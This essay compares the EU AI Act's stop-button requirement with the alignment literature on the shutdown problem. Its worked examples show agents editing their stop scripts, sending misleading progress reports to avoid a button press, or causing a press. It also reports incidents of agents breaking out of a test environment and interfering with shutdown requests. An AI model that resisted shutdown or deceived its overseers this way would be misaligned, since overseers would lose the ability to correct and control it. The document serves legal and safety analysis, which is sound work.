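# The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement and the shutdown problem

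## The stop button in law and the shutdown problem in theory

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they could do. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people who oversee certain systems be able to halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The shutdown problem comes from AI alignment, the field of research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It is the problem of designing a capable system that shuts down when told to, without trying to prevent the order or bring it about. Lawyers and alignment theorists both write about buttons, so the two topics are easy to confuse.

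### What the Act regulates

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Its strictest design duties apply to high-risk systems. Some other systems carry only a duty of disclosure; for example, people who use a chatbot should know they are dealing with a machine. The great majority of systems carry no new duties.

A system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as the AI in a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list of sensitive areas in an annex to the Act, which includes exam scoring, sorting job applications, visa checks and credit scoring. None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. An amendment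 of July 2026 delayed them to these dates, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards on high-risk systems.

Under Article 3 of the Act, the provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a scoring model to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such a person, here called an overseer, watches the system in use and stops it if needed.

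Article 14 sets out what the provider must build for the overseer. Most of its fourth paragraph concerns judgement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it out of habit, and disregard its output. The stop button comes last in the list, and it must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", so that stopping it does no harm.

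The Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This covers both a model that scores loan applicants and a program that works alone on a codebase for a day. The same stop clause applies to both whenever the use is high-risk, although they differ in the autonomy that gives rise to the shutdown problem.

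### Agents, expected utility and the shutdown problem

Theorists define an agent as a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. They usually model the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

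Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It assigns a utility of 10 to a complete move, 4 to a partial move, and 0 to no move. A quick method completes the move half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A careful method completes the move with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves a partial move, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and the agent picks it.

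If an operator will, with a probability of one half, stop the careful run before any record has moved, the careful method's expected utility drops to 0.5 × 8.2 = 4.1. The quick method finishes too soon for anyone to intervene, so the agent switches to it. The prospect of a stop alone has made the agent's behavior worse. If the agent can also edit the script that checks for the stop order, without losing any utility, and then proceed carefully, its expected utility returns to 8.2. The utility function has no term for the operator or the agent's own survival, so the incentive to interfere comes entirely from the value of finished work.

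The utility function is a modelling device. Nobody writes a table of numbers like this into a present-day agent built on a language model, and philosophers dispute how well utility functions describe artificial agents. But the function does give the word "reason" a precise meaning. In the model, an agent has a reason to interfere with a stop when some action that interferes has a higher expected utility than every action that does not. The agent can have such a reason without fearing death or bearing ill will.

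Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, present the shutdown problem as a small, formal part of the larger problem of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction, including shutdown, without deceiving the people who correct it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later gave the shutdown problem a tighter wording, which Thorstad (2026) presents alongside the original in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thornley's version, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use almost the same three parts.

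The competence condition is needed because a machine that does nothing would satisfy the others. The ban on causing the order responds to a practical risk. Soares and colleagues warn that if a designer makes shutdown too attractive to the agent, it might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press the button. Thorstad drops this ban because he does not assume that it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He also replaces the button with any request to shut down, which brings the theory closer to the Act's "similar procedure".

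Researchers still disagree about how hard the shutdown problem is. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be difficult to build competent agents that people could still shut down when the agents' actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. He argues that the existing arguments for this claim need further assumptions about what agents value and much more evidence. For example, an agent that also cared about human preferences might have a goal that conflicts with preserving itself.

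The button in the shutdown problem also differs in purpose from the one in the Act. Soares and colleagues studied the problem as a simple model for thinking about correction in general, not because they expected to fit buttons to real agents. Under the Act, a provider has to build the button and an overseer has to be able to use it.

### A credit-scoring model and a software agent

A bank might use a model to score loan applicants. Guidance in the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives nearly this example of a high-risk system, one that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The model takes in a row of data and returns a score. Engineers adjusted it until its errors on past loans were small, but the finished model does not choose among actions, and none of its outputs can keep it running. If the bank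 switches it off between two applicants, the second gets no score.

Stopping such a model can still cause trouble. The same guidance covers a credit agency that passes its scores to other firms for decisions on loans, housing or phone contracts. If the agency halts its model because the scores are wrong, the wrong scores stay in those firms' files. This makes it hard to define a safe state, but the difficulty doesn't come from the model's goals, since it has none about its own operation.

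A software agent on a long task is a contrasting case. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) defines an agentic AI system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it has direct access to tools such as command shells, file systems and browsers. If such an agent is given a day's programming work, and its instructions mention that an operator may stop it before it finishes, it has information about its own stop and can take actions, such as editing files, that could affect whether the stop works.

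A programming agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, since the classification depends on the provider's intended use. But if a provider sold the same agent to banks as a tool for collecting applicants' records and scoring them, that use would be on the Act's high-risk list, and the stop clause would apply to a system that plans.

Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building further agents that have no button. The credit-scoring model is nowhere near that point, but researchers have to find out by experiment how close current software agents are.

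### Three questions about a stop

Much of the confusion about stop buttons comes from running together three questions:

1. Can a person order a halt?
2. Does the order take effect?
3. Does the system have a reason to interfere with the order or with its effect?

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally model the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. They also include a decision by the agent before the request, because an agent can influence whether anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that a person spends talking to it. It might interfere with the request by steering the conversation so that the person never asks to leave, or with the request's effect by opening a new chat window after the person has asked.

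For the credit-scoring model, only the first two questions require any work. The bank needs an overseer with the authority and a control to halt the scoring, and it needs software that can handle a missing score. Even a stop this simple can fail, because people who are able to halt a machine, whatever kind it is, may not do so. Perez treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case, a stop that anyone may press and that requires no expertise. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and later died after his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked button, although the escalator did nothing to discourage them.

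For a software agent, the third question is open, and the answer to the second depends on how the stop works. In a cooperative stop, the agent must halt itself when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested stops of this kind. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop and gave the result to a model. The model could terminate, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Even when the signature was valid, the shutdown happened only if the model chose to terminate.

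In an enforced stop, software or hardware outside the agent's control halts the agent. Perez explains that this is possible because a language model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into action. When a model outputs a request to send an email, the email goes out only if the program that holds the email account sends it. Whoever controls that program can revoke its credentials or cut its connection, which ends the agent's activity through it regardless of what the model produces next. Most operating systems have long offered both kinds of stop for ordinary programs: a termination signal that the program can handle in its own way, and a kill command that it cannot handle.

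The enforced stop is the obvious choice for many purposes, but it can interrupt a job at a bad point. An agent halfway through moving customer records has a history of which ones it has moved and can use it to close the job in good order, whereas cutting its connection may leave two half-filled databases. Enforcement also depends on the assumption that the agent does not control the stop mechanism, which can be false. Perez recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion without any cooperation from the agents and before anyone there knew where it came from.

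Enforcement doesn't settle the third question either. An overseer decides whether to press the button based on what the system shows, so an agent that writes its own progress reports has some influence over that decision, even if the button works reliably.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents, delays or ignores a shutdown order, whatever its cause. An agent may carry on because finishing the task has the higher expected utility or because it believes the order is forged, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which. Resistance alone is therefore not evidence of an incentive to resist, and an agent that has complied so far may still have one.

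Article 14(4)(e) requires an external interrupt, meaning a halt ordered by a person outside the system. This requirement may address an agent's incentive to resist shutdown, because a provider cannot supply a stop that works on a capable agent without first making sure that the agent has no reason to defeat it. Or it may presuppose that the incentive is absent, as it is in the credit-scoring model, and so rely on someone else to solve the shutdown problem for capable agents.

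## What Article 14(4)(e) requires

Nearly every phrase of the stop-button requirement leaves the provider some choice. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The last, point (e), is to intervene in how the system operates, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that lets it halt "in a safe state".

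### The clause phrase by phrase

The word "enabled" describes a result, so an overseer whose stop button has no effect has not been enabled to interrupt the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that any overseer needs the power to change the system or its effects, which a broken stop button only seems to provide. Article 14(1) supports this reading, since it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. A provider whose button works only when the system happens to comply would struggle to show that the overseer can interrupt it.

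The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", by contrast, makes the duty less demanding for less dangerous systems. Article 14(3) lists the relevant factors: the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. Since autonomy is one of the factors, the duty should require more from the provider of an agent than from the provider of a scoring model, though the article doesn't specify how much more.

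The clause also puts "or" between "intervene" and "interrupt". To intervene could mean changing what a system does while it keeps running, for example by taking over one step of a job. Read literally, the clause would allow a provider to offer this and no way to halt the system, if that were proportionate. Under Article 14(3), the provider can also build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The provider of a scoring model might therefore tell the bank to install its own switch. Perez reads point (e) more strictly, as the one place in the Act that requires a provider to build the capacity to halt into the system, which is probably what the drafters wanted.

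The button is only an example, since the article also allows "a similar procedure". A typed command would fit this wording, as would revoking the password that a system uses to reach a database. The wording doesn't distinguish between a stop that relies on the system's cooperation and one that is enforced.

The Act does not define a safe state, but the procedure has to allow the system to reach one. So a plug that an overseer can pull at any moment may not be enough if pulling it does damage.

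### From a checklist to a legal duty

The stop button entered EU policy in 2019 through the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, voluntary guidelines published by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. The assessment list at the end includes questions about whether developers have a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether it aborts the whole process, aborts part of it or hands control to a human.

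The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had nearly the same point (e) as today, but it ended at "a similar procedure" and no longer mentioned stopping safely. In June 2023, the European Parliament restored that idea with an amendment that added the words about a halt in a safe state. The same amendment made an exception where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The final text of 2024 kept the safe state but dropped the exception. This matters for capable systems because the exception would have let a provider argue that its system performs better when nobody interrupts it.

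The July 2026 amendment left Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 unchanged. The core of the clause was therefore written before ChatGPT was released, and long before agents could work alone for a day.

### What the provider and the deployer owe

Before the system goes on the market, the provider must assess the necessary oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. Perez points out that the only technical measures named in the provisions requiring these two documents are those that help people interpret the system's output. A provider could therefore complete both documents conscientiously and still write very little about how to stop the system.

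Oversight under Article 14(2) should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist although the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, on whose commentary Perez draws, therefore describes the overseer as a "fail safe". The risks may arise from the intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which in the Act means use outside the intended purpose. An agent could edit the script containing its own stop order while a bank uses it exactly as intended, so Article 14(2) does not exclude this risk, even though it is not an example of misuse.

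The deployer assigns the overseers and can organise their work as it likes, provided it implements the measures the provider has indicated. Article 26(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, separately requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. An overseer's interruption may end a single run, whereas a suspension takes the system out of use until somebody decides to resume. The Act sets no conditions for resuming.

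This duty depends on knowledge the deployer may not have. The provider writes the instructions that guide the monitoring, and Perez notes that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover risks the instructions miss. Lena Enqvist observed in 2023 that the draft Act "vests much trust in providers".

### What Articles 9 and 15 add

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The first step is to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system can pose in its intended use (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and later steps include adopting targeted measures against them. The article doesn't mention shutdown, but the duty is general enough to cover it. If experiments have shown that some agents keep running after being told to stop, a provider that sells a similar agent can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

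However, the Article 9 duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information (paragraph 3, in SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system*). An enforced stop can reduce the risk from an agent that has a reason to resist shutdown, even if the reason remains. As long as such a stop is available, a provider has only a weak argument that the risk falls outside Article 9 because nobody knows how to design that reason away.

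Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. A stop button that fails because of a software error is a problem under both Article 15 and Article 14.

The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It should protect the stop against an outsider who disables it or forges an order to halt. Perez recounts one such forgery, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The paragraph does not cover an agent that disables its own stop, unless an outsider induced it to do so, because a system is not a third party to itself. Disabling the stop might count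 as a "fault" under the robustness paragraph, but that is debatable, since the agent may be pursuing its task as its developers trained it to.

The Act comes closest to naming this case in Recital 73. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. According to Recital 73, oversight measures should guarantee "where appropriate" that the system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that it responds to the person operating it. Such constraints would suit an enforced stop, and responding to the operator would suit a cooperative one. Both ideas were already in the 2021 proposal, so its drafters had at least considered that a system might override its limits, but they did not put either idea into Article 14.

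### Which systems the clause covers, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A single unit sold before that date also exempts all later units of the same type and model. A bank could buy a scoring model in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14 if the first copy went on sale in November 2027 and the design has stayed the same. A provider that regularly replaces the model inside its agent will find it harder to rely on this exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on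 2 August 2030.

Under the amendment, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Factory robots, for which a red button is the most natural solution, will therefore get their stop requirement from that regulation. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the law on those products already gives equivalent protection.

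The clause does not cover most software agents, because they have no high-risk use. It would not have covered the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 breakout, since the company had not put them on the market for such a use. The Digital Omnibus names agentic AI in a list of codes for the technologies that a certification body is competent to assess, but it adds no duty about stopping agents.

### What the text leaves open

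Perez, drawing on Fink, Enqvist and others, finds that the Act requires a stop function but sets no rule for its use. Several other provisions do require somebody to halt or withdraw a system, and comparing them with the stop clause shows what it leaves out.

| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Overseer, with means supplied by the provider | Intervene or interrupt | None stated | None stated |
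| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend use | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk | None stated for the suspension |
| Article 26(10) | Police force using biometric identification on recorded material | Stop the use for that search | A court or authority refuses permission | Immediately |
| Article 20(1) | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately |
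| Article 79 | Market surveillance authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall | Finding that the system breaches the Act | At most 15 working days for the operator to comply |

The overseer may interrupt the system, but the Act does not specify what happens if a manager objects. Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have the necessary "authority" and lets the deployer decide its extent. No public body can order anyone to press the button. A market surveillance authority can have a system recalled, which may include disabling its use, but that procedure is slower and is directed at a product. Perez also notes that the Act requires the firms involved to notify one another but does not require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

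Point (e) sets no threshold of evidence for halting a system, so an overseer may act on a hunch or wait for proof. Article 26(5) does set a threshold, "reason to consider", but it gives no deadline for the duty to suspend. Its phrase "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform. The drafters did set a deadline elsewhere. If a court refuses permission for a police search with biometric identification, the police must stop using the system for that search "with immediate effect".

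The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch* (2025), warned that rules based on oversimplified assumptions about human oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed duties. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. An auditor might check only that a stop button exists.

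Some of this vagueness is defensible. The clause covers both surgical robots and exam scoring, and no single deadline would suit both. Technical standards can supply numbers for each kind of product. But the variety of systems does not explain why Article 14 does not address a system that interferes with its own stop. Requiring the stop to work without the system's cooperation would not have made the clause harder to apply to exam scoring, because an exam-scoring model would trivially meet that requirement.

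### The clause applied to the two cases

For the bank's credit-scoring model, the clause requires little that a competent bank would not do anyway. A loan officer who distrusts a single score can disregard it under point (d) of Article 14(4). If many scores are wrong, the overseer must be able to pause the scoring, and the bank can send new applications to its staff. As a financial institution, the bank fulfils its monitoring duty under Article 26(5) by complying with the governance rules in financial law. That concession mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend seems to remain.

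A rejected loan applicant has no access to the stop button, but can ask the bank to explain the model's role in the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority. Perez considers this the right design for loans because the applicant wants the bank to revisit one decision, while stopping the system makes sense when the model makes systematic errors.

A harder case is a software agent sold to banks to gather applicants' records and score them. Suppose the provider offers a chat command as the stop, and the agent is supposed to wind up its work when it receives the command. This fits "a similar procedure", but it enables the overseer to interrupt the system only if the agent obeys, and the clause prescribes no test of that.

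An enforced stop would be more reliable, but a single button may not stop the whole agent. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the bank cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route, and if the model's operator stops answering requests, instructions the program has already sent may still go through. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A careful provider could use such an agreement to secure the ability to stop the agent at several of these places, although the article does not mention stopping.

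The duty can also fall on the bank. If the bank uses a general-purpose agent for credit scoring when nobody sold it for that purpose, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The firm that made the agent must then give the bank technical access and tell it about known failure modes, which would presumably include a tendency to carry on after a stop order. The firm has neither obligation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the bank must give its overseers a working stop for an agent it did not build. It could install an enforced stop on the tools and passwords it controls, but it probably couldn't retrain the agent to remove any incentive to work around that stop.

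## Why an agent may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown

### The argument from instrumental convergence

A system that has stopped running can do nothing more for its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a general argument on this fact, using the example of a robot that plays chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that the robot can play no more chess once it is switched off, so it gives a very low value to any action that allows this and will try hard to prevent being switched off. Omohundro did not think this was inevitable, and *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines such "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

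In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to agents in general and called the resulting thesis instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals would increase an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include continuing to operate and acquiring resources.

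Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a means can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad get a lot of what he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals might likewise leave its off-switch alone even if disabling it would serve one of them.

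This is a fair objection to a prediction about agents in general, but it is less reassuring to someone designing an agent. The scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank are goals too, and the designer has to find a way to give them to the agent. The agent in the earlier example, which moved customer records, had no such scruples, and its best plan was to edit the stop script.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make "a wide range of goals" precise by counting reward functions. They proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, most reward functions favour keeping options open over shutting down. In these models an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step, and shutdown is a state it cannot leave. Suppose the agent can shut down for a reward of 3 per step, enter a room on the left where it can get 2, or enter a room on the right where it can get 1. It will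 shut down, but if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s in the right-hand room, it will go right. Because the rooms contain several states and shutdown is only one, more of the possible swaps lead the agent into a room than into shutdown.

Thorstad replies that an agent maximises the rewards it has, not a shuffled version of them. Counting reward functions would predict behaviour only if training picked them more or less at random. He also shows that the result is easy to reverse by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of connected but harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour going in. Either the problem has a very easy solution, or we can learn little about what real agents will do by counting states.

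Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the count to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training, regardless of how it ranks situations that never came up in training. Thorstad finds this implausible for current models, which learn general features of situations. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The philosopher Gallow tested the convergence thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that agents with randomly selected desires have certain biases, for instance towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires, but these are much weaker than a settled policy of resisting shutdown.

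### A model with a button

Soares and colleagues assume that the designers choose the agent's utility function, and ask whether any choice removes the agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown. This lets them avoid the question of which goals are common.

The model has three steps. First, the agent acts. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent acts again, and some of the actions available at this step count as shutting down. The agent's first action can change the probability that the programmers press the button. For example, the agent might send them an honest progress report or one that leaves out an error.

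The utility function has a part for each case. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets the utility of its ordinary work, which the programmers have specified as well as they can but do not fully trust. If somebody presses it, the agent gets a fixed number for shutting down and a lower number for doing anything else. The number for shutting down, or shutdown value, is up to the designers. Soares and colleagues want the whole function to meet at least five conditions:

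1. After a press, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The fourth condition rules out the case where an agent switches itself off but leaves a copy running. Carey and Everitt rule it out by defining a system as shut down only if its subagents have also stopped.

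The first condition is easy to meet, because the agent shuts down whenever it observes a press as long as the shutdown value is higher than the alternative. The difficulty is that the agent may act beforehand to make a press less likely. Suppose its default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of no press is 0.5. A manipulative action, such as the misleading report, takes some effort and is worth only 9, but it raises the chance of no press to 0.9. If shutdown is worth 0, the default action has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the manipulative one has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent manipulates.

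If the designers raise the value of shutdown, the agent loses less from a press. Manipulation no longer benefits the agent once shutdown is worth more than 7.75. But if the designers raise the value too far, the agent gains from a press. Suppose another action, also worth 9, raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The agent benefits from taking that action once shutdown is worth more than 10.25.

| Shutdown value | Default action | Action that makes a press less likely | Action that makes a press more likely | The agent's choice |
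|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Prevent |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 | Tie between default and prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 10.25 | 10.125 | 9.125 | 10.125 | Tie between default and cause |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Cause |

Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. By their Theorem 1, if an action gives up some of the value of the work to make a press less likely, there is always a shutdown value low enough for the agent to prefer that action. The proof supplies a threshold:

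value of the manipulative action − (chance of no press by default × cost of manipulating) ÷ increase in the chance of no press

In the example, this threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which an action gives up some value to make a button press more likely. The agent prefers that action once the shutdown value is high enough, and the threshold in the example is 9 + (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 10.25.

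The designers therefore have to set the shutdown value between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues suggest making it equal to the most the agent could achieve without a press, which is 10 in the example. But they note that the less the agent loses by manipulating people, the closer the value has to be to this figure. If the two interfering actions are worth 9.9 instead of 9, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people while giving up very little, so the designers have the least room for error with the agents for which they need it most.

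The band of suitable shutdown values also moves when the value of the job changes. Suppose the agent discovers halfway through that the job is worth twice as much as expected, so that the default action is worth 20 and the interfering actions 19. The band then runs from 17.75 to 20.25, and a shutdown value of 10, which was suitable at the start, now gives the agent a reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues therefore consider utility indifference, a correction that adjusts the shutdown value automatically. The next section describes it.

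In this example, an agent with a shutdown value of 0 shuts down whenever its programmers press the stop button, but it prevents most presses by misleading them. The agent would therefore pass a test that checked only whether it shuts down after a press.

It is also hard to define the behaviour the designers want to rule out. Soares and colleagues note that some actions fit the inequality in Theorem 1 without being manipulative. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making sure that a subagent obeys shutdown commands, which could reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. Soares and colleagues are also sceptical of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers then has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception misses. They argue by analogy that the way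 to fix a toaster that burns bread is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

### Thornley's trade-off between usefulness and shutdown

The theorems of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise expected utility, and critics can doubt whether real systems do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves related results from weaker assumptions about an agent's preferences. He considers a situation in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. His first theorem has six assumptions:

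- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- The agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- Whether it has tried to interfere with the button does not matter to the agent in itself.
- Shifting probability between prospects that the agent regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
- If the agent finds one prospect at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
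- The agent prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it prefers.

If all six hold, an agent that prefers the prospect without a button press to the prospect with one will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. Interfering has no downside for the agent in this setting, so even a slight preference is enough.

Thornley's second theorem limits how often a useful agent can be indifferent between a short run and a long one. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a run of either length. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among runs of equal length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to the short run with three, because it prefers the long run with five to the long run with four. By the same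 reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 it prefers one run to the other, so it often has a reason to interfere with the button.

The argument assumes that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. It would not apply to an agent that didn't care whether it found four facts or five, but nobody would want to use such an agent.

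Patience creates the same conflict. In Thornley's third theorem, an agent gives up some progress on its task when it works on its off-switch. But a patient agent gives up early gains for larger later ones, as most useful work requires. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the next step and discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Thornley considers making the agent impatient a promising option, but an impatient agent is a poor choice for a job that takes a day.

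Thornley uses his assumptions to look for a solution, and does not claim that every useful agent will resist shutdown. A designer can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if the agent violates at least one of the assumptions. On a first inspection, Thornley found none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help. The one he would prefer to drop is the assumption that the agent can rank everything. Thorstad objects that agents trained along these lines perform worse, because they learn not to favour longer runs even when a longer run would let them do much more good.

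### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad's main objection to the first theorem is that Thornley leaves out the step in which somebody asks the agent to stop. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked for anything. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference about eating has not changed, and he also has a preference about what to do once Thorstad has asked.

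A shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on will do harm, since people usually have a reason for wanting to stop a machine. The agent may therefore prefer shutdown even if all six of Thornley's assumptions hold. Second, interfering now means defying a request, and an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will not regard defying as equal to complying. Such an agent violates the assumption that interference doesn't matter in itself.

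The first effect depends heavily on the agent's goals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10, stopping is worth 0 and serious harm is worth −100. If the agent thinks the chance of harm is 1 percent, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If a request to stop raises its estimate to 20 percent, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the agent prefers to stop. But if its utility function has no term for harm, a harmful outcome counts as 0 and carrying on is still worth 8. The agent then prefers to carry on, and it learns from the request only that someone may be about to press the button.

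Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown problem could respond by assuming that agents will be largely unconcerned with human preferences, or badly confused about them. He thinks they have yet to defend this assumption. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do so is very different from one that causes an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

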